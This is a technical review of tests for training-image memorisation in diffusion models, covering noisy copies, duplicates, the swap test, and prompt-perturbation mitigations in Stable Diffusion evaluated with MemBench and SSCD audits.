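Viewers can see past the grain because the eye blends neighbouring pixels. Averaging over a 4 × 4 block of pixels, which is an eighth as wide as a CIFAR-10 photograph, cuts independent noise by a factor of four, to about 4 or 8 grey levels. A deer's body and the edge between grass and trees are usually larger than such a block, but the deer's ears may be only a pixel or two wide and could disappear.

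A computer can also still find the source easily. Noise adds about s²d to the squared distance to every training image, so it hardly changes their order. With D = 10 and s = 0.2, the second photograph's squared distance exceeds the source's by about 100, and random variation changes that gap by only about 4. Unless values below black or above white are cut off, s would have to approach 1, the whole range from dark to bright, before a nearest-neighbour search often returned the wrong photograph. Much less noise is enough to stop the ratio test from detecting the copy, even though the source is still the nearest training image.

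### Averaging several noisy outputs

If a model produces the same copy repeatedly with fresh noise each time, averaging the outputs removes most of the noise. The noise in an average of k outputs has standard deviation s/√k.

At s = 0.2, or 51 grey levels, the noise has length 11.1, more than the spacing of 10. A single output has a distance ratio of 0.74 and counts as new under every rule in the table. Averaging ten outputs reduces s to 0.063 and the ratio to 0.331, so the average counts as memorised even under the stricter 1/3 rule. The margin is narrow, and a careful tester would average a dozen or more. Three outputs are enough for the looser rule, and the D/4 rule needs twenty.

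The tester needs to know which outputs share a source. Someone who runs the generator can keep the starting noise fixed and redraw only the perturbation, but an outsider has to group the outputs by similarity. Nasr and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion, predicting a copy if at least ten of the 500 outputs for a caption were nearly identical to one another.

With added noise, their approach would need a different limit for "nearly identical". At s = 0.2, two noisy versions of one CIFAR-10 photograph differ by about 0.28 per pixel value, and noisy versions of two neighbouring photographs differ by about 0.34. These figures vary by only about 1%, so a limit between them would separate the two cases well. The limit of 0.15 that Nasr and colleagues used to compare outputs with training images would group no images together.

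Averaging also requires the noise to have a mean of zero at every pixel. Ordinary image files can break this condition because they cannot store values darker than black. At s = 0.2, setting negative values to zero leaves a black pixel about 20 grey levels too bright on average, however many outputs one combines.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that random changes to the weights need not satisfy the condition either. They approximate the output as a function of the weight change v and find a term that depends on v². Suppose a pixel changes by 3v + 2v². A weight change of +0.1 then raises the pixel by 0.32, and a change of −0.1 lowers it by 0.28. The two weight changes cancel, but the average pixel is still 0.02 too high. Averaging the outputs of many altered generators therefore gives the original copy plus a fixed shift. If the shift alone is longer than 0.35D and points towards no other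 training image, the average will pass the stricter 1/3 rule however many outputs go into it. Failing to recover the photograph by averaging would then be weak evidence that the model had lost it.

### Duplicates in the training set

The noise needed to defeat the test is proportional to D, so it is zero when the training set contains the same photograph twice. Even an exact copy of that photograph then counts as new under Gu and colleagues' wording, because its distance to both is zero, and zero is not less than a third of zero. Buchanan and colleagues write "less than or equal to", which detects the exact copy but not one that differs by a single grey level in one pixel.

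Near-duplicates cause the same problem to a lesser degree. If the second photograph is at a distance of 1 instead of 10, noise of less than two grey levels is enough to turn a copy into a non-copy. Saving a copy as a medium-quality JPEG adds an error of about 0.02 per pixel value. If this error had a random direction, it would be enough for any CIFAR-10 photograph with a neighbour closer than about 3.

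Models are also most likely to copy these photographs. Nasr and colleagues searched among duplicated images because earlier research had found them orders of magnitude more likely to be memorised. On a training set with duplicates, the ratio test can therefore miss much of the copying before anyone adds noise.

Removing the duplicates solves this, though finding them takes some work. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019), which looks for CIFAR test images that also appear in the training set, points out that searching for identical pixels misses versions of a scene with different contrast, colour or position. It instead trains a network on the dataset and compares the network's internal descriptions of the images. To measure copying, one could remove duplicates only from the comparison images, which would correct the test without retraining the model.

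### Smooth and blurred images

Plain skies cause more false alarms under a fixed distance threshold as the training set grows. Maciazek and Allison show this with an "attack" that ignores the model and always returns the same picture. If a share κ of all photographs lies within the threshold of that picture, the chance that at least one of N training images does is 1 − (1 − κ)ᴺ. With κ = 1%, the chance is 63% for 100 training images and above 99.99% for 1,000.

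Nasr and colleagues had a similar problem when they grouped Stable Diffusion's outputs. Many different pictures seemed alike because they shared a grey background. They cut each picture into 16 square tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles, so that two pictures matched only if every part did. This works well against shared backgrounds but doesn't help with noise, which raises the distance in every tile by about the same amount.

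Blur can also cause the ratio test to miss a real copy. The squared distance between two photographs is the sum of a part due to broad shapes and colours and a part due to fine detail. Suppose the broad part is 60 for the source and its neighbour, and each photograph's fine detail, which is unrelated to the other's, adds 20. Their squared distance is then 100, so D is 10 as before. A blurred copy of the source that keeps the broad part but loses all the detail is at a squared distance of 20 from the source and 80 from the neighbour. The ratio is 0.25, so the copy counts as memorised with c = 1/3 but as new with c = 1/9.

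If the source has more detail, the nearest training image may be a different one. If the missing detail puts the blurred copy at a squared distance of 50 from its source, a smooth photograph with almost no detail would be closer if its broad part differed from the copy's by only 40. Averaging several outputs cannot correct this, because blur removes the same detail every time.

### Comparing with more neighbours

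Several papers replace the second-nearest image with a larger group, such as the ten next closest in Gegenfurtner and colleagues' experiment. If one of those ten is an exact duplicate of the source and the others are all at distance D from it, their average squared distance from the source is 0.9D², and the noise needed to turn a copy into a non-copy falls by only 5%. But using ten images fails for a photograph that appears eleven times or more, because all ten are then duplicates too.

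Nasr and colleagues' calibrated distance for CIFAR-10 divides by half the average distance to the 50 nearest images, so it tolerates more duplicates. It is zero for an exact copy, and adding noise moves it towards 2, the value for an output equally far from all 50 images. If values below 1 counted as copies, the noise needed to turn a copy into a non-copy would be about 0.58 times as long as the source's typical distance from those 50 images. The stricter 1/3 rule requires less noise, but the calibrated distance fails in the same way.

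The choice of neighbours can also change the result for the same outputs. Nicoletti and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR photographs of cars and deer to see which it would memorise first. The second-nearest image to a generated car was sometimes a deer, which made the average distance to the second neighbour fluctuate. They took the second neighbour only from the output's own class so that the fluctuations would not shift when the cars counted as memorised. This restriction can only lengthen the second distance, so some outputs that would otherwise count as new will count as memorised.

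*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* reports the number of outputs below its cut-off, the average ratio and the lowest ratio. The two ratios help show whether outputs are just above the cut-off or far from it, which a memorisation rate doesn't show. But noise raises both ratios too. A set of perfect copies with 20 grey levels of noise and a spacing of 10 would have an average ratio of about 0.4, and so might a set of new pictures that each resemble one training image more than the rest.

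## Testing the measures on generators whose copying is known

Researchers can learn what a measure responds to by applying it to generators whose copying they already know about, either because they built the generator to copy or because they checked its outputs against the training set. Majhi and Bagchi did this with 29 small generators, partly to show that an older test gives false positives for copying.

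### Using held-out images to decide what is too close

The older test comes from Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*. They measure the distance from every output and every held-out image to its nearest training image. They then compare each output with each held-out image and count how often the output is further from the training set. If the model's outputs are distributed like real images, this should happen in half the pairs. A lower share means that the outputs are too close to the training set, which they call data-copying, while a higher share means underfitting, where the outputs resemble real images too little. The final score is the share's difference from one half, measured in standard deviations, and is negative when the model copies.

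To check the test, they built a generator that picks a training example at random and adds Gaussian noise of adjustable width. On points in a plane, the score was strongly negative for narrow noise, near zero for the width that best fitted the held-out data, and positive for wider noise. Any result is therefore possible for a generator that only adds noise to its training examples. This is reasonable for points in a plane, because a slightly shifted point is as good a new example as any other.

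It would be less reasonable for the pixels of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the score of such a generator would reach zero when the length of the noise was about the typical distance from a held-out photograph to its nearest training photograph. If that distance is 10, the noise is about 46 grey levels, more than either 1/3 rule allows. With more noise, the test would indicate underfitting even though every output was a training photograph with heavy noise added. Meehan and colleagues knew that pixel distances match perception poorly, and they used a neural network to reduce each image to 64 numbers before testing image generators.

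### Copying reported where there was none

Majhi and Bagchi tried the test on artificial data, where each example was a list of ten numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. They drew 200 training examples and 200 held-out ones. Their generator drew 500 new lists from a narrower bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1, and never used the training examples.

The score was −9.8, meaning the output was further from the training data than the held-out example in only about 26% of pairs. If outputs and held-out examples were equally likely to be further away, such a score would almost never occur by chance. But the generator could not have copied anything. Its outputs lay near the middle of the data, and a point near the middle is close to nearly everything, including training examples it has no connection with.

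| Generator | Average distance to nearest training example (held-out examples: 2.14) | Score of Meehan and colleagues | Swap test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow (0.7), no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Right width (1.0), no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Too wide (1.3), no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Right width, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The generator that copied had a much weaker score than the narrow one that did not. Larger samples make the problem worse. Majhi and Bagchi prove that the score of a generator like the narrow one falls without limit as the numbers of outputs and held-out examples grow.

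Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, had found the same fault. Their artificial data formed five clusters, and one of their generators produced only the five cluster centres. This generator scored −16.1 on the version of the test that averages over regions of the data, while a generator that returned only training examples scored −25.3.

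Results from Stein and colleagues suggest that a loss of variety can lower the score of real image generators. They ran one large diffusion model, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, at two strengths of guidance, a setting that pushes each picture towards its label and reduces variety. The score was +34 with weak guidance and −43 with strong guidance. They found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying by any of their ImageNet models, so the drop probably reflects the loss of variety. Low variety may also explain a result of Meehan and colleagues, who found negative scores for an ImageNet generator until they turned a setting that controls variety almost to its maximum, and concluded that the generator produced too many images near its training examples.

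The test can also miss copying. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) describes a generator that copies some of the time and otherwise produces outputs too far from the data, so that the two errors cancel out overall. Meehan and colleagues anticipated this, so they divide the data into regions and average the scores. But the test can still miss copying in an area that the division does not separate from its surroundings.

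### The swap test

The narrow generator was close to the held-out examples as well as the training examples. Majhi and Bagchi therefore test whether a model's outputs resemble its training images more than they resemble similar real images. They take equal numbers of training and held-out images and choose a statistic that measures how much more the outputs resemble the training images. They compute it once with the true labels, then shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" among the real images and recompute it, usually 199 times.

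The p-value is (1 + k)/200, where k is the number of shuffles that give at least as large a value as the true labels. If the model's outputs don't tend to resemble its training images more than the held-out images, the true labels are like one more random shuffle, and the p-value will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any statistic and any sample size, as long as the held-out images are a random split from the same pool as the training images.

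Suppose ten outputs copy ten different training images and no output is close to a held-out image. After the labels are shuffled, each copied image has an even chance of being labelled "training", so all ten get that label in only about one in a thousand shuffles. With five copied images, this happens in about one in 32 shuffles, and with four, in about one in 16. A model therefore has to copy about five different images before a count of copies can give a p-value below 0.05.

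If the ten outputs all copy the same image, half of the shuffles give the same result as the true labels, and the p-value is about 0.5. The swap test would therefore miss a model that had collapsed onto one training photograph. The altered model of Gegenfurtner and colleagues, which drew the same deer from three starting points, would be an example if that deer was a training image.

### Results on 29 generators

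Majhi and Bagchi trained 16 small diffusion models on between 100 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They also trained 13 generators of two older types, variational autoencoders and adversarial networks. They generated 500 images with each model and counted copies using their usual cut-off, a quarter of the median spacing.

Four diffusion models clearly copied training photographs. The one trained on 100 photographs produced 483 copies, two trained on 200 produced 401 and 394, and one trained on 500 produced 103. Another 24 generators produced at most six copies each, and none of the 13 older-style generators produced any. The remaining model, trained on 1,000 photographs for three times as long as the others, produced 24 copies, and the researchers set it aside as a borderline case.

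They compared several statistics. The nearest-neighbour fraction is the share of outputs whose nearest real image is a training image rather than a held-out one. The near-duplicate count is the number of outputs whose distance to a training image is at most a quarter of the spacing, minus the number within the same distance of a held-out image. The statistic they recommend sums a similar count over all cut-offs from zero to a quarter of the spacing, but counts distinct training images instead of outputs.

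| Statistic | Copying generators detected (of 4) | Non-copying diffusion models flagged (of 11) | Other non-copying generators flagged (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of Meehan and colleagues, read as they proposed | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| The same score in the swap test | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour fraction in the swap test | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Near-duplicate count in the swap test | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommended statistic in the swap test | 4 | 1 | 0 |

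The recommended statistic flagged one of the 24 non-copying generators, which doesn't count against it because a 5% error rate would produce about one false alarm. The nearest-neighbour fraction flagged seven, but Majhi and Bagchi regard these flags as correctly detecting overfitting rather than copying. The seven models' outputs were slightly closer to the training images than to similar held-out ones, though hardly any were copies. Nasr and colleagues used similarly faint traces to tell which photographs a model had trained on. Someone who wants to know whether a model retains anything about its training set might prefer the nearest-neighbour fraction, while someone looking for reproduced photographs would prefer the near-duplicate count.

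The shuffles also show why the older score gives wrong results on real generators. Its average over shuffled labels should be zero, but it ranged from −10.8 for the diffusion models trained on 200 photographs to +14.8 for one of the adversarial networks. In pixel distance, the diffusion models' outputs were closer to all real images than real images are to each other, while the adversarial network's outputs were further away.

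The near-duplicate count's perfect record is limited evidence of its accuracy, because the researchers used the same quarter-of-the-spacing rule to decide which generators copy. Under that rule, a generator that output only training photographs with added noise 30% as long as the spacing would have counted as a non-copier. An adversarial network trained on only 50 photographs raises the same doubt in practice. It made no copies by the rule, but 83.6% of its outputs were nearer to a training image than to any held-out one. Majhi and Bagchi treat this as overfitting without reproduction, which may be right, but a distance rule cannot show whether a viewer would recognise any of the 50 photographs in the outputs.

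### Noisy copies with a known amount of noise

Majhi and Bagchi also added copies by hand. They started with 500 outputs from a model that was trained on 5,000 photographs and had copied none of them. They replaced some outputs with noisy copies, each of a different training photograph. The length of the noise was 5% or 20% of the spacing. Then they ran the swap test against 1,000 training and 1,000 unseen photographs, five times at each setting.

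With ten copies among the 500 outputs, the near-duplicate count and the recommended statistic detected the copying in every run at both noise levels. With five copies, they detected it in three to five of the five runs. The nearest-neighbour fraction needed about 50 copies, because an output that is not a copy still has a roughly even chance of being nearest to a training image. Without any copying, about 250 of the 500 outputs would be nearest to one, give or take 11. Ten copies raise the expected number by only five, which is too few to notice, while 50 copies raise it by 25.

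Noise at 20% of the spacing is faint (about 9 grey levels if the spacing is 10) and still within the quarter-of-the-spacing rule. The experiment therefore shows that a few slightly noisy copies can be found among many new pictures, but it does not test copies noisy enough to pass as new.

The near-duplicate statistics might still detect some of those. For the swap test, Majhi and Bagchi first reduce each image to five numbers, each a weighted sum of all the pixels that captures a broad pattern of light and colour. Independent pixel noise mostly cancels in these sums, leaving about 4% of its length (√(5/3,072) ≈ 0.04), so noise of length 10 shrinks to about 0.4. But the reduction also brings different photographs closer together. In the diffusion experiments, outputs made between 5 and 35 chance contacts with held-out images. The swap test allows for such contacts, but they make a small number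 of real copies harder to detect.

Widening the cut-off would be another way to include noisier copies. When Majhi and Bagchi widened it from a quarter to half of the spacing, the near-duplicate count began to flag models that had not copied. When they narrowed it to 0.15 of the spacing, the count missed the model trained on 500 photographs, even though about a fifth of that model's outputs were copies. Their recommended statistic was somewhat less sensitive to the cut-off, but it also flagged a model that had not copied at the wider cut-offs.

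A separate experiment added noise to copies of 200 training photographs, varying it from 2% to 80% of the spacing, or roughly 1 to 37 grey levels. The nearest-neighbour fraction was exactly 1.0 throughout. The first interaction scale, which is half the smallest distance between any output and any training image, rose steadily from 0.010 to 0.383 of the spacing. The final value is slightly below 0.40, half of the 80% noise level, because it comes from the copy that received the least noise.

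Adding noise can therefore leave a measure's result unchanged or make it misleading, depending on how the measure uses distances. The table compares five measures on a generator that outputs only noisy copies of its training photographs, with all distances in pixels. The first three rows are calculations for a photograph with typical spacing.

| Measure | What happens as the noise grows |
|---|---|
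| Near-duplicate count | Misses the copies once the noise is longer than 0.25 of the spacing |
| Ratio test with plain distances and a cut-off of 1/3 | Misses them above 0.35 of the spacing |
| Score of Meehan and colleagues | Reports copying up to about one full spacing, then underfitting |
| Nearest-neighbour fraction | Stayed at 1.0 up to 0.8 of the spacing, the most noise tested |
| First interaction scale | Rose in proportion to the noise |

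A measure that is insensitive to noise is useful for judging a method that may only have added noise. About 90% of the outputs from Gegenfurtner and colleagues' original model were copies. If the other 10% were equally likely to be nearest to a training image or a held-out one, the model's nearest-neighbour fraction would be about 0.95. The fraction should have stayed there if changing the weights had only made the images noisier, and fallen towards one half if the altered model had begun to produce new images.

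The nearest-neighbour fraction cannot show whether the copies are still recognisable, because it gives the same value for noise of one grey level as for noise of 37. The first interaction scale provides that information, but it depends on a single pair of images, so one clean copy among hundreds of noisy ones would bring it close to zero.

Neither statistic shows how many different photographs a model copies. Majhi and Bagchi made one set of outputs with one copy of each of 100 photographs, and another with 20 copies of each of five. Both sets had a nearest-neighbour fraction of 0.592. A count of different photographs gave 92 for the first set and 10 for the second.

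### Reconstructions that lose detail

Stein and colleagues tested measures on imperfect copies made without pixel noise. They used a face generator that builds each picture in 62 layers and can compute the values each layer needs to reproduce a given training photograph. They kept these values up to a chosen layer and drew the rest at random. Keeping 41 layers gave an almost exact reproduction. Keeping fewer replaced more of the original face with other plausible content, and keeping none gave an unrelated face.

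They made 30,000 pictures at each of eight depths and compared them with the training set using DINOv2, a network that describes the content of images. The score of Meehan and colleagues was positive below 15 layers, so it did not indicate copying there, and became increasingly negative beyond that. A second measure, the percentage of outputs judged "authentic" because they are not unusually close to a training image, fell from nearly 100% to 20%. A third measure hardly changed, even for near-exact reproductions.

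The first two measures therefore respond to copying when nothing else varies, but real generators also differ in quality and variety. Stein and colleagues computed both measures for 13 CIFAR-10 generators, then replaced the training set with test images that had not been used in training. The scores hardly changed, so they mostly reflected something other than memorisation.

Stein and colleagues tried to repair the older score by swapping the outputs and the training images. The new version compares how close the training images and the test images lie to the outputs. It gave much more sensible scores, −0.9 for the generator that produced only cluster centres and −16.7 for the one that returned training examples, but it still did not track the amount of copying well across the CIFAR-10 generators. They recommend searching for copies directly with the relative pixel distance of Nasr and colleagues,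 which is good advice for ordinary outputs but not for noisy ones. The search also takes work and needs tuning for each dataset.

### When the ratio test could not separate the models

*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* shows that the ratio test works on one dataset and fails on another. The paper compares a standard diffusion model with two kinds of variant. In the first, the network does not receive the noise level as an input. The second also trains the network to aim at a blend of several neighbouring training images instead of a single one.

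On 1,200 photographs of pet cats and caracals, a long-eared wild cat, the ratio test clearly separated the models. It flagged 128 of 1,000 outputs from the standard model, 92 from the first variant and between 4 and 11 from the blended ones. It failed to separate them on CIFAR-10, even though the researchers could see differences between the models' outputs. They explain that images there have many close neighbours, so the gap between the nearest and second nearest is a weak indicator of copying. Copies were also too rare to affect an average ratio much. The researchers eventually found about five per 1,000 outputs from the standard model.

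They found these copies with a longer procedure. They generated 100,000 images from each model and divided the distance from each output to its nearest training image by the average distance to the next 49 nearest. They kept the 1% of outputs with the lowest ratios, then used an image classifier's features to compare each of these candidates with its nearest training image. A candidate passed if the feature distance between them was less than twice the distance from that training image to its own nearest neighbour. Finally, a person looked at each remaining pair.

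| Model | Copies found in 100,000 outputs | Copies without three repeated car photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 514 | 324 |
| No noise level given | 447 | 264 |
| Blend of 10 neighbours | 530 | 238 |
| Blend of 30 neighbours | 426 | 172 |

Three car photographs that appear repeatedly in CIFAR-10 accounted for many of the copies. The model trained on blends of ten neighbours seemed to copy more than the standard model when these photographs were included, but it copied about a quarter less when they were left out. Blending does little to prevent the copying of a photograph whose nearest neighbours are other versions of itself.

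At its first step, this procedure would cope with added noise better than a fixed cut-off does. Noise raises all the ratios, but the copies would still tend to have the lowest ones, and the procedure always keeps the lowest 1%. The copies could still fail the later checks. Heavy noise may change the classifier's features, and the person checking the pairs was asked whether the two images were nearly identical in fine detail, which a noisy copy and its original are not.

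## Random words in the prompts of Stable Diffusion

Somepalli and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion's outputs for copies in 2022. A year later, their paper *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* proposed adding a few random words to the prompt to reduce copying. The result may be a new picture, the training photograph again, or something that has little to do with the prompt. It should not be a grainy version of the photograph, because this noise is added before the image is generated and the model still removes visible noise from its output as usual.

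### Why some captions return a training image

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, point out that one prompt usually gives varied pictures when the starting noise changes, while different prompts with the same starting noise often give similar layouts and colours. With a few captions from the training set, however, the model draws nearly the same training image whatever the starting noise. These captions can look ordinary, as do "Mothers influence on her young hippo" and "Foyer painted in HIGH TIDE", two examples from *Broken Memories* by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

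The prompt acts on the picture through guidance. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampling program uses

(empty prediction) + s × (prompted prediction − empty prediction),

where the guidance strength s is usually 7.5. The difference in the second bracket is what the text contributes, and its length can be called the text signal. For captions that trigger copies, the signal is unusually large, and multiplying it by 7.5 lets it override the starting noise. Majhi and Bagchi measured a median text signal of 2.5 for such captions at the first step, against 0.9 for ordinary ones.

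Wen and colleagues use the text signal to detect memorised prompts. After the first step of a single generation, which takes 0.2 seconds, they detected 76% of memorised prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. They also traced the signal to particular tokens, the words and word fragments into which the program splits a prompt. Changing the two most influential tokens could largely stop the copying, while extensive changes to the rest did not. Some of the influential tokens were symbols or trivial words that people would be unlikely to suspect. The makers of Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid reproducing a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl, but other prompts still recreated it.

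Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, offer an explanation of how a few tokens gain such influence. A text encoder called CLIP turns the prompt into 77 embeddings, or lists of numbers, one for each position. CLIP's training directly optimises only the embedding of the marker that ends the text. Prompts are usually shorter than 77 tokens, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the empty positions by repeating this end marker. All memorised prompts known from earlier work had fewer than 40 tokens, so for each one the image model received more than thirty near-copies of the same embedding.

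To see which embeddings mattered, Kim and No erased some of them and compared the new output with the original. When they erased the embeddings of the prompt's own words, the pictures kept most of their structure, with an average SSCD similarity of 0.42 to the originals. When they kept only the words' embeddings and erased those of the end marker and the padding, the similarity was 0.04 and the pictures lost their structure.

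This fits the earlier finding about influential tokens, because the encoder processes the prompt from left to right and the end marker's embedding includes information from everything before it. Changing a word before encoding therefore changes the end marker's embedding and all its near-copies, while erasing the word's own embedding afterwards has little effect.

Kim and No also note that exact copying is much rarer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose padding no longer repeats the end marker. But the training data changed too. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, link the rarity of exact copies in newer models to the removal of duplicates from their training sets. Comparing the two versions therefore can't show how much the change in padding contributed.

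### How to disturb a prompt

Somepalli and colleagues inserted random tokens or numbers at random places in the prompt. They typically made four insertions, each of which changes the end marker and therefore the padding. They also added Gaussian noise to the embeddings after encoding. If that noise is independent at every position, the image model may average some of it away across the thirty near-copies.

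Before generation starts, the method of Wen and colleagues adjusts the prompt's embedding up to ten times. Each adjustment is in the direction that most reduces the text signal at the first step, rather than in a random direction. The method stops when the signal reaches a chosen target, so that the embedding keeps as much of its meaning as possible.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, changed how the image model uses the embeddings. In cross-attention, each part of the picture takes a weighted average over the token positions, and for memorised prompts the weight concentrates on a few of them. Their method moves weight to the marker at the start of the text, which contains no information about the words after it because the encoder processes text from left to right.

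None of these methods changes the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues say that such methods leave the memorised images in the model and are only meant to mask them.

### The first results, and a benchmark

To test their method, Wen and colleagues made a model that copied by training Stable Diffusion further on 200 images, each repeated 200 times, together with 120,000 other images. They compared five settings of their method with inserting one to eight random tokens, which they regarded as the best of Somepalli and colleagues' methods. Both approaches lowered the SSCD similarity between the outputs and the repeated images. At the same similarity, their optimised embeddings gave pictures that fitted the prompts better, as measured by the CLIP score, which compares a picture with a text. Random tokens often failed to stop the copying and sometimes added unwanted objects.

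In *MemBench*, Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) doubted that results from such artificially overtrained models would hold for the original Stable Diffusion. A later comparison by Huang and colleagues supports this doubt. On the original model, rescaling attention reduced the share of outputs with an SSCD similarity above 0.5 from 57% to 29%. On a further-trained model, the share was 54.5% with and without rescaling. Huang and colleagues applied the method only when its built-in detector was triggered, and the identical scores suggest that this never happened on the further-trained model.

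Another method in the same comparison did much better on the further-trained model. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2025) proposed this method, which adjusts the starting noise. It left 35% of outputs above 0.5 on the original model and none on the further-trained one. Yet Huang and colleagues give its average similarity as 0.394 for both models. If that is right, many of the outputs from the further-trained model must have been just below the threshold, and so still quite similar to training images. The repeated figure could also be a misprint.

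MemBench, Hong and colleagues' benchmark, uses the original models. It contains 3,000 prompts that trigger copies in Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,500 that do so in Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 345 and 218 in the largest earlier collection. Earlier searches started from the captions of the training set, which had since gone offline. Hong and colleagues instead start from a sentence and replace one word at a time. A language model proposes candidates, and the program picks one at random, with a higher probability for words that produce a larger text signal. They generate pictures from the resulting prompts, look for matches on the web with a reverse image search, and check the matches by eye.

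The benchmark scores a mitigation by SSCD similarity, CLIP score and a measure of how attractive the images are, so it penalises methods that avoid copying by producing poor images. It also includes ordinary prompts, since a mitigation in daily use would affect those too. Every method Hong and colleagues tested made images match their prompts less closely. They also found that mitigation could lower image quality, including for prompts that had never caused copying.

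The benchmark may favour the method of Wen and colleagues, because its search selects prompts with a large text signal and their method works by reducing that signal. Captions that trigger copies without an unusual signal would seldom get into the benchmark.

### An audit of single images

MemBench counts an image as copied if any output has a similarity above 0.5. Majhi and Bagchi wanted a rule with a known error rate. Their swap test works only on a whole model, because with one image there are no labels to shuffle, so they compared each image with controls.

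Sixty-one of the training images behind MemBench's prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 were still online, and they had 1,826 prompts in total. For each image, Majhi and Bagchi took the median SSCD similarity between the image and the outputs from its prompts. As controls, they used 300 captions of training images that the model had not memorised, generated 12 pictures from each caption, and compared them with the caption's training image.

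An image's p-value is (1 + k)/301, where k is the number of controls with a median at least as high. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values, finds the largest n for which the nth smallest is at most 0.05 × n/61, and accepts the n images with the smallest p-values. This keeps the false-discovery rate at 5%, meaning that on average no more than 5% of the accepted images are false alarms.

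The audit certified 36 of the 61 images. With that many certified, the p-value limit is 0.0295, so at most seven of the 300 controls could score as high as any certified image. In practice, an image needed a median similarity above 0.179 to be certified, far below the usual threshold of 0.5.

Each matched control, like each suspect, has a caption that describes its image. This keeps the audit from mistaking a shared subject for memorisation. A new picture of a red sofa, made from a caption about a red sofa, will resemble the sofa in the training image more than it resembles a random landscape. When the test was whether outputs resembled their source more than they resembled random images, 596 of 2,365 unmemorised images counted as memorised. To check the matched controls, Majhi and Bagchi treated 61 of them as suspects and calibrated on the other 239. In 20,000 random splits, the audit certified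 a control only 0.01% of the time.

The fixed 0.5 rule flagged 39 images, and the audit certified 30 of them. The other nine had a typical median similarity of only 0.122, but about 7% of their outputs were above 0.5. The model probably does copy these nine images, but too rarely for a median to detect. When Majhi and Bagchi instead compared each image's highest similarity with the highest similarity of each control, they certified about 46 images.

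Pixel distance detected very little of this copying. Only 39 of the 1,826 outputs were within a quarter of the spacing of a memorised image, and these were copies of five images. In comparison, 447 outputs had an SSCD similarity above 0.5.

### What is left after mitigation

Majhi and Bagchi then regenerated all the pictures, including those for the control captions, under each mitigation, so that every method had its own controls. They ran the method of Wen and colleagues with two targets for the text signal, 1.6 (roughly MemBench's setting) and a stricter 1.0.

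| Mitigation | Images certified (of 61) | Images flagged by the 0.5 rule | Outputs above 0.5 | Typical similarity, memorised images | Typical similarity, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 | 447 | 0.329 | 0.064 |
| Four random tokens | 11 | 22 | 171 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Four random numbers | 10 | 22 | 181 | 0.066 | 0.058 |
| Rescaled attention | 6 | 17 | 114 | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| Optimised embedding, target 1.6 | 0 | 21 | 73 | 0.064 | 0.061 |
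| Optimised embedding, target 1.0 | 0 | 9 | 21 | 0.046 | 0.048 |

An image can lose its certificate after only a small drop in similarity, so Majhi and Bagchi also measured the drop directly. Every mitigation lowered the median similarity of all 36 certified images. The typical drop was between 0.26 and 0.43, depending on the method, while the controls changed by less than 0.01.

These results are good evidence that disturbing the prompt changes the content of the picture. SSCD's training included heavy blur and compression, so a slightly degraded copy should have kept much of its similarity, but the typical similarity fell to about the level of pictures that were never copies. The number of pixel copies also fell, from 39 to between zero and three. The controls' similarity stayed steady, but this is weaker evidence because it started near 0.06 and had almost no room to fall.

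But random tokens and random numbers did not stop copying altogether, since nine of the same images remained certified. These nine had been no more similar to their outputs beforehand than the images that lost their certificates, so the strength of the original copying doesn't explain the difference.

Other images still appear occasionally. With random tokens, the images that the 0.5 rule flagged but the audit did not certify typically had 7% of their outputs above 0.5. If outputs are independent, someone who makes 20 pictures from such captions has about a 77% chance of getting at least one copy, and a single copy may give a photographer grounds for complaint. With the optimised embedding at a target of 1.6, the audit certified nothing, yet 21 images produced at least one output above 0.5.

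The stricter target worked best but also interfered more with ordinary prompts. With a target of 1.6, the method changed 73% of the trigger prompts and 6% of the control captions. With a target of 1.0, it changed 92% and 42%.

### Ruined pictures and broken copies

One would expect a similarity of 0.05 to the training image from a good new picture, but also from a picture of something else entirely or a grey smear. The audit can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure the quality of the outputs or whether they fit the prompt.

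Huang and colleagues warn that a low memorisation rate may mean only that the model has generated an image unrelated to the prompt. They compared several methods on 500 prompts that had triggered copies. One, by Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), reverses the guidance early in generation, so that the image first moves away from the prompt.

| Method | Outputs with SSCD similarity above 0.5 | CLIP score |
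|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 0.323 |
| Optimised embedding | 46.2% | 0.317 |
| Random tokens | 30.0% | 0.308 |
| Rescaled attention | 29.2% | 0.317 |
| Reversed guidance | 9.4% | 0.285 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.0% | 0.290 |

The two methods with the least copying also have the lowest CLIP scores. Huang and colleagues criticise reversed guidance for straying too far from the prompt, but their own method's CLIP score is only 0.005 higher. They support their criticism partly with sample pictures, in which their outputs fit the prompts better. This judgement may be fair, but readers can check it only on the examples shown.

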